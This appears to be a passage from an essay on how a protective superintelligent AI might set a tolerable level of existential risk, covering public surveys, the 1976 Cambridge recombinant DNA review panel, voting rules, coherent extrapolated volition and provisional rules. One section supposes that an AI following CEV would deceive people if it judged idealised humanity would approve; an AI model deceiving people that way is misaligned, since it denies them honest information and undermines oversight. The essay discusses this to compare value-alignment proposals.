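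These values affect which outcomes count as existential catastrophes. As Cremer and Kemp read Bostrom's definition, humanity would suffer one if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Many people would call that a success. If the public voted only on the tolerated level of risk, Bostrom would already have decided which outcomes it covers. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study catastrophes separately from the question of which futures are good, and to use surveys and public deliberation to find out which risks people think are worth taking. They also argue that it is dangerous to let a small group with one moral theory decide for the species, because every moral theory sometimes recommends things that almost everyone finds wrong.

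A defender of the field could reply that an unpopular view can still be correct, which Cremer and Kemp accept. A defender could also reply that people can fear extinction without holding any of these three beliefs, as Ord argued by appealing to what we owe to the past. Cremer and Kemp answer that such reasons support caring about extinction, but not giving it the overriding priority that strong longtermists do. This seems right, and a protective AI would have to take the difference into account, because nearly everyone might want a low tolerated level of risk while disagreeing about how much to sacrifice for the last reduction in it.

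### Doubts about the voters

The usual objection to a vote is that people understand tiny probabilities poorly. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that 25% of Australians believe AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next 20 years. Many of the rest probably think the chance is too small to mention rather than zero, but a pollster cannot tell whether they mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 10 million. *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, an earlier survey, found that about a third of Australians thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years. More people called extinction at least moderately likely in that survey than saw any risk of it in the Roy Morgan one. The longer period may explain some of the difference, but the wording probably matters too.

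The answer also depends on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people attending an event at Harvard. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe was about 50%, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, so it does not represent the public, but people who vote or speak at public hearings also choose to take part.

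A second objection is that the result binds people who had no say in it, including children, future generations and anyone who did not vote. Democracies accept this for ordinary laws because a later electorate can repeal them, but extinction is irreversible.

### What Australians said they would accept

The closest thing to a public vote on the tolerated level of risk is the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), which 933 Australians answered in 2025. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes the choices respondents were given and how they answered.

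| Choice | Answer |
|---|---|
| AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation | 94% expect this |
| Delay advanced AI by 10 years to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% in favour |
| Delay it by 50 years | a majority in favour |
| Accept a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer | half refuse |

These descriptions paraphrase the questions and leave "catastrophic" undefined, so some respondents may have pictured extinction and others something from which humanity would recover.

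The answers are far more cautious than Bostrom's simple life-expectancy calculation, which would justify a risk of up to 33% in exchange for another 20 years of life. Half of the Australians refused a 1% risk, even if climate change would be solved as well. This fits Haggstrom's suspicion about ordinary people, though he had a much longer life in mind. With a random sample of 933, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the true share could be slightly above or below half.

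The support for delay is just as hard to reconcile with Bostrom's model. If ten years of research would cut the risk by nine tenths, then under his formula for people now alive, it is best to launch once the risk is below about 10%. A 5% risk would therefore justify launching immediately, but four fifths of the respondents preferred to wait ten years. Most would wait 50 years, by which time a large share of them would be dead. As Noetel describes it, the question did not offer anyone a 1,400-year life, so the responses are an imperfect test of the model. But people who support a 50-year delay are probably thinking about more than their own lifespans.

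The same people also gave very different answers to different questions. If 94% want aviation standards and only half refuse a 1% risk, then at least 44% want aviation standards but did not refuse a 1% risk, assuming that everyone answered both questions. By Noetel's figures, a passenger's risk of death is 1 in 30 million per flight, so a 1% risk is 300,000 times larger. People who would accept it need not be inconsistent, because the second question offered them something in return. But no single number describes what they tolerate, and an AI could set almost any level by choosing which answer to use. None of the trade-offs went below a risk of 0.5%, which is 50,000 times the medical programme's yearly risk.

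### The comparison with flying

Noetel concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than the public will accept. The comparison is between flying, which has a 1 in 30 million risk per flight and about 150 deaths a year, and expert forecasts that put the risk of an AI catastrophe at between 2% and 12% by 2100. A flight takes hours and the forecasts cover about 75 years, so the ratio depends on how one matches the two periods. The table uses the lowest forecast, spread evenly over the period, and assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone unless stated otherwise.

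| Comparison | How many times riskier AI is |
|---|---|
| Total risk by 2100 against one flight | 600,000 |
| One year's risk against one flight | 8,000 |
| One year's risk against 20 flights | 400 |
| Expected deaths per year | about 14,000 |
| Expected deaths per year, if the catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity | about 1,400 |

Noetel seems to have derived his multiple of 4,000 from expected deaths. He compares the danger to five Dreamliners crashing every day, and 4,000 times 150 deaths is 600,000 a year, or five full airliners a day. Comparing expected deaths is legitimate, but it doesn't show how the danger compares with the risk per flight, and it treats a small chance of a vast disaster as if it were a steady death toll.

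Every row of the table is far above 1, so if the forecasts are roughly right, AI is much more dangerous than flying. But the respondents may not have been setting a limit on catastrophe. Someone who says AI should be as safe as an airliner may be thinking of AI as a product they use.

The standard is also ambiguous when applied to the medical programme. The programme exposes each outsider to a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million, the same as taking three flights, which many people would accept for a holiday. But if aviation safety means no more than 150 expected deaths a year, the AI must forbid the programme because its expected toll is 800.

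### How the question changes the answer

In September 2026, pollsters asked Americans about trade-offs without giving probabilities. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported a Public First poll for Politico. Respondents would rather let the United States fall behind than accept more danger to keep its lead in AI, by 43% to 37%, and they favoured a pause in developing more advanced systems by 48% to 31%. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that same month that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. People may not take "pause" and "stop" to mean the same thing, and a voter who is offered "slow down" can choose a middle course.

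Public opinion can also change quickly. Public First asked its questions in a week when two employees of the AI company Anthropic had publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10%. In Australia, over a period when the news was mostly less dramatic, Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that the share of people who think AI's risks outweigh its benefits rose from 52% to 64% in two years. If a vote fixed the tolerated level of risk for a century, that level would depend heavily on the month of the vote.

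The best evidence on how people judge extinction itself comes from *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019). The researchers asked people to rank three outcomes, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. Anyone who chose the second difference found extinction uniquely bad, because the first difference involves many more deaths.

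Other groups got different versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third group read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if some people survived, and none if everybody died. A fourth read that survivors would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression.

| Version | British respondents who found extinction uniquely bad | American respondents |
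|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Very good long future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues infer that people who get no prompt focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. If every death counts equally, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion deaths plus the loss of humanity's future. Someone who finds the second difference greater must therefore value that future at more than 4.8 billion lives. The medical programme isn't worth its risk to anyone who values that future at more than 2 billion lives, so such a person should vote against it, at least if its findings help only people alive today. In Britain, a few sentences about the long term would raise the share of people whose answers imply a vote against the programme from about a quarter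 to half.

Even so, the unprompted answer is not necessarily the true one. Respondents who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that careful thought may lead people to that view. But the reminder gave only one side of a philosophical dispute. Also telling respondents that people who are never born cannot miss their lives might have pushed the answers back. Whoever worded the ballot in a vote on the tolerated level of risk would have a great deal of power over the result.

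The study also supports Cremer and Kemp's complaint. Among people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86% found extinction uniquely bad without any prompt. They may have thought harder about extinction than the public has, or the cause may attract people who already hold that view.

### The Cambridge panel

A small group that has months to hear evidence should be less influenced by a single sentence. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up such a group in 1976 to decide whether Harvard and MIT could do research with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms.

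Scientists had first tried to settle the matter themselves. In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met in California and agreed on how to resume experiments they had voluntarily stopped (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines. Harvard was then planning a P3 laboratory, the second-highest of four levels of physical containment. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings, and the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also voted to create a review board.

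The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because the dispute had begun among scientists and few who knew the subject had an open mind. Instead, he picked eight residents from different parts of the city. They included a structural engineer, a public health nurse, the secretary of a hospital's board, a businessman who had once been mayor, and two doctors, one of them a specialist in infectious diseases.

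They had to consider whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in the city. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, they listened to 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. *One city’s concern*, a press report of the time, adds that they found that neither the risks nor the advantages of the research were properly known. They still agreed unanimously that it could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the national ones.

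The most important addition required P3 experiments to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside the laboratory. The biochemist Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, thought this precaution strict enough for the highest containment level. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that Daniel Hayes, by then the board's chairman, defended it as extra caution "at not much trouble to the researcher". Both Meselson and George Wald, a biologist who opposed the research, praised the panel's work.

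Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci proposed a complete ban in February 1977 and lost. He then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the panel's rules, but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned any experiment too dangerous for P3 containment with the weakened bacteria. It required laboratories to train their staff and investigate unusual illnesses among them, and set up a city committee to inspect the work. Cambridge Day calls Cambridge the first American community to regulate such research, and many others followed. Decades later the city's committee was overseeing gene-editing experiments.

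The panel showed that ordinary residents could master a technical dispute well enough to satisfy experts on both sides. It is much harder to know whether they judged the risk correctly, because even if the research had carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year, there would still have been a 95% chance of no disaster in the 49 years since. The panel also never set a tolerable probability. It started from the NIH's rules and added precautions, so experts had already largely decided what was safe enough. And it mostly kept to the question it was given. The geneticist George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA at Harvard in those years, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse.

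### Counting the votes

A public vote on a number needs a rule for combining many answers into one. Suppose the AI asks everyone how much medical research may add, at most, to the yearly risk of extinction, and 35% answer 1 in a billion, 30% answer 1 in 10 million and 35% answer 1 in 100,000.

| Rule | Resulting limit | Medical programme |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all answers | about 1 in 280,000 | permit |
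| Median, the answer in the middle | 1 in 10 million | permit, at the limit |
| Highest level that at least two thirds tolerate | 1 in a billion | forbid |
| Lowest level that at least two thirds want to enforce | 1 in 100,000 | permit |

The mean is a poor choice because a few extreme answers can dominate it. If 1,000 pranksters among 8 billion voters answered "100%", they would raise the mean by more than the programme's entire risk. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% for an AI catastrophe but a mean of 16.2%. With a median, nobody gains by exaggerating, since a voter who prefers 1 in a billion would have the same effect on the result by answering zero.

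The median does not reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose 20,000 people have a disease that only the programme can cure, while the members of a religious community consider any human-made risk of extinction a grave sin. Each patient and each member of the community counts for no more than somebody who picked a number without much thought. A nearly indifferent majority can outvote patients whose lives depend on the result.

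A supermajority rule lets a minority block a change, but only if the minority is large enough. A third of voters who mildly dislike the programme could stop it as easily as a third who are terrified of it, while the 20,000 patients would be too few to block anything. The result also depends on what happens when neither side reaches two thirds. In the example, requiring two thirds to permit a risk gives a limit 10,000 times lower than requiring two thirds to forbid it. Somebody has to choose the default, and that choice may leave voters little to decide.

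On a deliberative panel, a small minority can try to persuade the others. If the AI drew 100 members at random, a group that made up 1% of humanity would have a 63% chance of getting at least one seat. The patients would almost certainly get none, but they could testify. A panel can also change the proposal instead of choosing a number. In Cambridge, the scientists got their laboratories, and opponents who had wanted a ban got safety rules that went beyond the national guidelines. A panel judging the medical programme might likewise permit it if the riskiest experiments stop. But a panel doesn't guarantee a minority anything, because members who are indifferent to the patients can ignore them as freely as voters can.

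A panel's fairness also depends on who chooses it. Cremer and Kemp borrow a definition of an elite as a group with the power to decide that random selection would be unlikely to produce. Cambridge's board would count as an elite if its advice were binding in practice, since eight residents drawn at random would probably not include two doctors, a former mayor and another former councillor. Random selection would avoid creating such an elite, though people who accept an invitation to spend months on extinction risk may differ from those who decline.

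### Who may vote

The council decided only for Cambridge, although dangerous bacteria would not have stopped at the city limits. One councillor, Barbara Ackerman, told her colleagues that if scientists couldn't do the work in their laboratories, they would do it in their basements in Belmont, the next town. Extinction would affect every country, so a national vote on the tolerated level of risk would impose one country's choice on the rest. A world vote would avoid this but still leave out children. If parents cast extra votes for them, a couple with four children would have three times as many votes as a childless couple.

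Future people are harder to include. They outnumber the living even by the lowest estimate that Thorstad collected. If trustees cast one vote for each of them, the living would lose whenever the trustees agreed with one another. Parliaments could instead give the trustees a fixed share of the vote. In the example above, trustees who all chose 1 in a billion would set the median if they held more than about 23% of the votes.

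The strictest limit is not obviously the right choice for the trustees, because future people might benefit from the research too. The trustees would have to work out, without being able to ask, how future people would weigh that benefit against the risk of never being born.

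## Working out what people would want on reflection

A poll cannot show what people would want on reflection, even people alive today, since a short reminder of the long term changed many of the answers Schubert and colleagues got. Under extrapolated preference, the AI would work out what people would want if they had heard every relevant fact and argument and had time to think them through. It would base the tolerated level of risk on that, not on the first answers or the prompted ones.

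In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser and a pseudonymous co-author, crazy88, traced the idea to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, writing in 1874. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) illustrates its appeal with a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible, so getting what she wants would not benefit her. Ideal-adviser theories therefore hold that what is good for a person is what a fully informed, perfectly rational version of that person would advise.

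### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) turned a similar idea into a plan for a superintelligent AI that would act for all of humanity. In its simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Box A is Fred's decision, but box B is his volition, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would model people's minds and predict what they would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together.

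Besides correcting mistakes, the third condition excludes desires that people hope to outgrow. Suppose Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow his hatred. The AI should not count the wish to murder as part of Fred's volition. The last condition means that the AI would predict how people would influence one another, instead of extrapolating each person in isolation. People's wishes about the procedure also count, so if someone would want one of their own desires left out, the AI would leave it out.

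Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolated wish. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is, muddle is how much it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. Wishes are coherent when many people strongly share them, with little spread or muddle, and few strongly object. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

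The AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and it should heed objections even from extrapolated future selves who are very different from us. For example, if future selves we can't understand would probably treasure cheesecake, that is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with it now. Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the whole calculation is too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

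The plan is meant mainly to find out what people would want in its place, which might be a constitution, a legislature or something nobody has thought of. The extrapolation might therefore produce a number for the tolerated level of risk, or it might show that people would want somebody else to choose one.

Yudkowsky wrote that he might scrap the idea in 2005, and before publishing it he had decided that his rules about coherence might make the first procedure too hard to replace. He was also unsure whether extrapolation would bring out the best in people. If 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish on reflection, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and he saw no way to rule this out without imposing his own values on everyone. He refused to write in a bill of rights for the same reason, and he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

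### Bostrom's version and a proposed floor

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" to mean giving an AI a way to discover the right goals instead of a list of goals, which might leave out something people value. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as an early version of this. Bostrom also considers an AI that does whatever is morally right, and a weaker version that does what humanity would prefer on reflection among the actions that morality permits. If gambling with future generations to benefit the living is wrong, the weaker version would refuse to do it even if everyone would want it on reflection.

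A later version of CEV uses another of Bostrom's ideas, a parliament of competing moral views. According to *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, under a 2016 restatement, extrapolated delegates for billions of people would negotiate and vote on what the AI does.

*Position* (2026) agrees that an AI should aim at something better than people's present preferences, but objects that CEV requires designers to solve the whole extrapolation problem. It proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that would hold whatever people might want. An AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity would approve. Under the floor, a protective AI would have to be honest about how much danger it left in place, even if it concluded that people would be happier not knowing. But the floor does not set a tolerable level of risk, so somebody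 would still have to do so.

### Whether caution would survive

Extrapolation would probably change some attitudes to risk. In the pill experiment, many people turned down $220,000 to avoid a risk of death that, by HSE's figures, the average Briton ran on the roads about every five minutes. Some might take the money once they knew this, which would suggest that they had misjudged a small probability. Others might understand the comparison and still refuse.

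Extrapolation might also remove caution that comes from loss aversion. In the comments on Muehlhauser's post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky noted that people typically feel a loss 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. What counts as a loss depends on where they start, and experimenters can exploit this to make them prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. He concluded that extrapolation would have to replace these reactions with consistent values for outcomes.

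This could determine whether the AI allows the medical research programme. If each death it causes counts twice as much as each life it saves, the yearly balance is 2,000 − 2 × 1,800 = −1,600 lives, and the AI forbids it. If all lives count equally, the balance is +200.

The Allais choices are harder to dismiss as a mistake. Suppose Lena takes the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second, and an economist explains which axiom this breaks. Lena understands the argument and still makes the same choices a year later. She says she values being sure of a million, and in the second choice she can't be sure of anything. She has no false belief left to correct. Greater intelligence would not obviously change her mind, since Buchak understands the argument as well as her critics do and still rejects it.

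The designers could overrule Lena by requiring everyone's extrapolated preferences to obey the axioms of expected utility. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues for building in axioms of rational preference that most people accept, because an AI that merely imitates people also copies their oversights. This makes sense for circular preferences, since someone who notices that they would pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started usually wants to stop. But the axiom Lena breaks is much more controversial, and she does not regret breaking it.

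The AI could instead treat Lena's caution as it would Fred's hatred, by asking whether she would want it to count. If it comes from a panic she is ashamed of, the AI should leave it out. If she thinks of it as prudence and wishes she were even more careful, the AI should keep it and perhaps strengthen it. Two people could then make the same choices, one out of fear and the other because of a value she holds.

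Longer reflection might also change how much people care about those who do not yet exist. For example, someone who squares probabilities, as in Buchak's weighting with k = 2, might never have thought about future people but would value humanity's future at 10 billion lives after thinking about them.

| What extrapolation does to this person | Balance of lives per year | Medical programme |
|---|---|---|
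| Changes nothing | 1,000 − 1,600 = −600 | forbid |
| Removes the caution | 1,000 − 800 = +200 | permit |
| Removes the caution and adds concern for the future | 1,000 − 1,800 = −800 | forbid |
| Keeps the caution and adds concern for the future | 1,000 − 3,600 = −2,600 | forbid |

An AI that stopped after removing the caution would permit the programme. If it let the same person think for longer, it would forbid the programme again, so the designers would have to decide how much reflection is enough.

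### Several versions of one person

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel called it "unworkable" to define a person's good by what they would prefer if fully informed. Muehlhauser and crazy88 tested his four objections against coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

The first is that people change, so a person has many possible advisers, who may disagree. Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest simulating many versions of the person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade in a parliament. The answer this produces depends on the parliament's rules. If 60 of 100 versions are risk-neutral and 40 square the probabilities, a majority vote permits the medical programme. If the AI instead averages their weights, it counts the accident risk as a loss of 0.6 × 800 + 0.4 × 1,600 = 1,120 lives, more than the 1,000 the programme otherwise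 gains, so it forbids the programme.

Sobel argues that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can spoil their judgement of another. An ideal adviser would have to live each life, forget it, and then remember them all at once, which might distort the adviser's judgement or even cause madness. Members of a parliament need to live only one life each. But if one member has survived a pandemic and another has lost a child to a curable disease, neither can fully appreciate what the other knows.

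The fourth objection matters most for a protective AI. An adviser used to a far better existence might see ordinary human life as we might see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the real person would be better off dead. Such an adviser would see little harm in a high risk of extinction. Muehlhauser and crazy88 concede that a parliament may not solve this. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that an adviser with consistent values would not see ordinary life as a loss, because it would no longer measure lives against its own. Another reader thought the adviser would want to raise the person to its own level rather than let them die, but an adviser with that aim might still accept a large risk to raise everyone.

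The philosopher Connie Rosati questioned whether people should care what an ideal adviser wants. Norlin (1995) explains her argument with the example of a tactless person who hurts her friends. Her adviser needs empathy to understand the friends' discomfort. If the tactless person has no empathy herself, the adviser's wishes matter no more to her than the wishes of an imaginary chocolate-loving self would matter to someone who hates chocolate. Similarly, an adviser who vividly imagined a trillion future lives might demand a very strict limit on existential risk on behalf of someone who feels nothing for those lives. Rosati also argued that an adviser who could fully appreciate very different lives would have no settled personality with which to choose between them.

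Norlin replies that Rosati never shows that such an adviser is impossible, and that her arguments do not affect a more modest version in which advisers know only what the real person is capable of knowing. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) proposes counting people's ideals among their motives, so a tactless person who would like to be kinder has a reason to listen to the adviser. Both replies keep the adviser close to the real person, so an extrapolation of this kind would resemble the Cambridge panel, whose members were still recognisably themselves after spending 100 hours on the evidence.

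Muehlhauser and crazy88 add that an AI can work with a reasonably accurate guess, while a theory of what is good for people must give the right answer in every case. This helps if most versions of a person want a limit near one in a million, but it does not help with the medical programme, where a small difference in k changes the verdict.

### People who still disagree

Even if each person had a single extrapolated view, people's views might differ from one another's. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, notes that ideal-adviser theories then need a way to combine the advisers' rankings. Yudkowsky expects many disagreements to disappear because they come from errors of fact or poor reasoning. He also thinks that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. For example, Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, but the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther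 King reinforce one another.

Recent critics doubt that a shared answer exists. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome* (2025) puts CEV among approaches that assume something "true and deep" beneath people's disagreements. *Positive Alignment* does not assume that human flourishing has a single coherent endpoint. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) calls the idea not very useful. It discusses a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist accept each other's arguments and find that they agree.

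The same work mentions the view that stopping AI from killing everyone should be uncontroversial, because all people have an interest in not dying. On reflection, people probably would agree that extinction is bad, but that wouldn't settle how much to sacrifice to prevent it. Philosophers have studied the arguments for consequentialism for generations and are still divided. They might agree after another thousand years of discussion, but nobody has much evidence either way.

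The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that people who distrust what an AI would value on reflection may have grounds to distrust what other people would value too. People can usually keep some distance from neighbours whose values they distrust, but not when the decision is about a risk of extinction, which everyone shares.

Yudkowsky's advice to leave options open therefore settles less than it seems to. While the AI waits for people to agree, some limit on risk already applies. Forbidding the medical programme protects humanity's options, because extinction would end them all, but it ends every option for the 2,000 patients a year who die without it. His rule that prevention needs less agreement doesn't settle the matter either, because both groups want to prevent something, the outsiders an accident and the patients a ban.

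### Checking the answer

People alive now might not be able to tell whether the AI had extrapolated their wishes correctly. Yudkowsky points out that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, so horror at the result does not prove that something went wrong. He considers appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could switch the AI off before its final launch but could not steer it. They might get at most three attempts, because otherwise they could keep trying until they got a future they liked.

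A Last Judge could recognise a world full of misery, but would find it much harder to spot a badly chosen level of risk. Even at a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, there would be a 99% chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe, and during that century the world might look just as safe as one with a risk of 1 in 10 million a year.

The designers' choices could also determine the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people have preferences at several levels, that it is unclear which level should have authority, and that interacting with an AI partly creates the preferences the AI is meant to satisfy. An AI that talked to people every day about engineered pathogens would probably make them more cautious than one that talked about dying patients.

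Yudkowsky admits that the programmers' first definition of volition may have huge effects. He hopes that extrapolated people would improve it, but accepts that different definitions could lead to different endpoints, each the best by its own standard, as long as each is a good place to live. This may be too relaxed for attitudes to risk. An extrapolated Lena might be glad to have lost her caution if the designers began by imposing expected utility, but might think that procedure reckless if they began by preserving her caution. Either way, she would approve of the procedure that produced her, so we could not use her approval to tell which procedure was right.

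### A level for the meantime

The AI would have to protect humanity while it was still working out what people would want. If the risk of catastrophe stayed at 1 in 10,000 per year and this work took 50 years, there would be about a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe before the AI had an answer. The AI could finish sooner and accept a less reliable answer, but how long it should spend depends on how much risk people would tolerate, which is what it is trying to find out.

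Yudkowsky encounters the same circularity when he discusses wisdom. People cannot use their wiser selves' definition of wisdom to decide who their wiser selves are. They have to start with what they believe now and improve it step by step. An AI that extrapolated people's attitudes to risk would likewise have to start with a provisional level of acceptable risk and revise it.

The provisional level might have to last if people's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate. Yudkowsky wants an AI to shut down in that case, but a protective AI that did so would expose humanity to every danger it had been holding back. He also suggests that CEV might do no more than "emergency first aid", meaning measures that most people would clearly support on reflection. A rough prediction might be enough for this, such as 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree. Deflecting an asteroid would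 presumably qualify, but the medical programme might divide people too evenly.

One provisional rule is to allow no more than today's risk. Nobody has to choose a number, but today's risk may be very high. If it stayed at the 17% per century that Shulman and Thornley assumed, the chance of a catastrophe within 50 years would be about 9%. If the AI removed the existing dangers, the rule would let it add the risks of more than 18,000 medical programmes.

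A second rule is to use the most cautious reasonable level, as Buchak recommends for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know. The AI would then forbid the medical programme. Over 50 years, 100,000 patients would die as a result of the ban, which would spare 50,000 volunteers. Somebody would also have to decide which attitudes to risk are reasonable.

The third rule is to hold a vote now, which people could repeat every few years. In the earlier example, the median vote was 1 in 10 million, which just permits the programme. The result would still depend on the wording of the ballot. Yudkowsky expects direct voting to take over once people are wise enough, so this rule would reverse his order by putting the vote first.

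| Provisional rule | Medical programme | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No more than today's risk | permit | the ceiling may be far too high |
| Most cautious reasonable level | forbid | patients die while the AI deliberates |
| Current vote | permit, at the limit | wording and timing affect the result |

The AI could also compare the harm from wrongly banning the programme with the harm from wrongly permitting it. If people turned out to be risk-neutral and to care only about the living, a 50-year ban would have lost 10,000 expected lives. If they turned out to care equally about a trillion future people, permitting the programme for 50 years would have lost about 5 million. This comparison favours caution, but only because the second view includes so many more people. The same reasoning could justify almost any sacrifice in the meantime.

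Combining the three rules seems better than using any one alone. The AI could treat today's level of risk as the maximum and reduce risk wherever people would give up little. It could apply the cautious level to new risks until people had voted, then follow the vote until the extrapolation produced a clear result.

### What reflection could settle about the programme

Extrapolation would remove some of the disagreement about the medical programme. Some opponents may think 1 in 10 million is a substantial chance of dying this year, and some supporters may think it is the same as zero. Outsiders might also learn that the programme improves their own chances of survival, if they could all benefit from its findings. The remaining disagreement would mostly be about attitudes to risk, the value of future people and the importance of consent.

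If consent is set aside and the findings help only people alive today, the first two can be combined in one condition. Let F be the value that people would place on humanity's future, in billions of lives. The AI should permit the programme if

k × (8 + F) < 10

With a k of 1.1 and an F of 1, the left-hand side is 9.9 and the AI permits the programme. If k rises to 1.2, the left-hand side is 10.8 and the AI forbids it. To decide, the AI would have to predict k and F for people who had thought far longer than anyone has, and a small error in either could reverse the decision.

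## Assigning the decision

If a small error in predicting k or F can reverse the verdict on the medical programme, it matters who makes the prediction and who may overrule it. The other methods raise the same issue, since somebody has to choose the price of a life or word the ballot. The work divides into four tasks, which don't all have to be done by the same body.

| Task | Question about the medical programme |
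|---|---|
| Estimating the risk | Is the yearly chance of the accident really 1 in 10 million? |
| Setting the level | How much existential risk may all human activities together add each year? |
| Applying it to a case | Does this programme get a share of that total? |
| Changing it | Who may raise or lower the total later, and how? |

Risk managers in other fields already separate some of these tasks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order, in which an organisation first decides what would make a risk acceptable, then analyses how likely and severe the harm is, and only then compares the two. Koessler and colleagues explain that this order matters for AI companies because they have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable once they have seen the estimate.

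### Who could hold each task

Experts have a good claim to estimate the risk, and a very capable AI might have a better one. But when there is little data, an estimator who wants a particular answer can often get it. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors or dividing the estimate among several people. For a biological attack, one person might judge the chance that terrorists think of a weapon, another the chance that they acquire the ingredients, and so on through production and release. Someone who sees only one step can't easily steer the total. A shared bias would still be serious. If the risk is the product of five probabilities and everyone halves theirs, the result is 32 times too low. A protective AI's estimates would need outside checks too, above all its estimate of its own risk of failure.

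Elected bodies have a better claim to set the level, because the choice is a question of value. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define acceptable risk, and want a public discussion of what society will accept. But regulators are usually appointed, so their authority depends on the instructions that elected politicians give them. Without such instructions, regulators can reach very different answers, which better calculations would not obviously reconcile. A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite compares limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. British regulators of dangerous goods in transit found a chance of 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and 1 in a million acceptable. Swiss regulators of tunnels and fixed installations set the corresponding limits at 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion, both 100,000 times stricter.

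No elected body represents everyone whom extinction would kill. Governments could agree on a level by treaty, but if each had one vote, a citizen of a small country would have far more weight than a citizen of a large one. The people affected also have their own claim to a say. Giving each of them a veto would block any decision, but they could have a right to a hearing before anyone sets the level.

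Applying the level differs from setting it because thousands of projects may need a decision each year. A parliament could not examine them all, but an AI could do so quickly and apply the same rule to each. Outsiders and patients should still be able to appeal, since they may know things that the calculation leaves out. For example, some volunteers may have joined only because they could find no other work.

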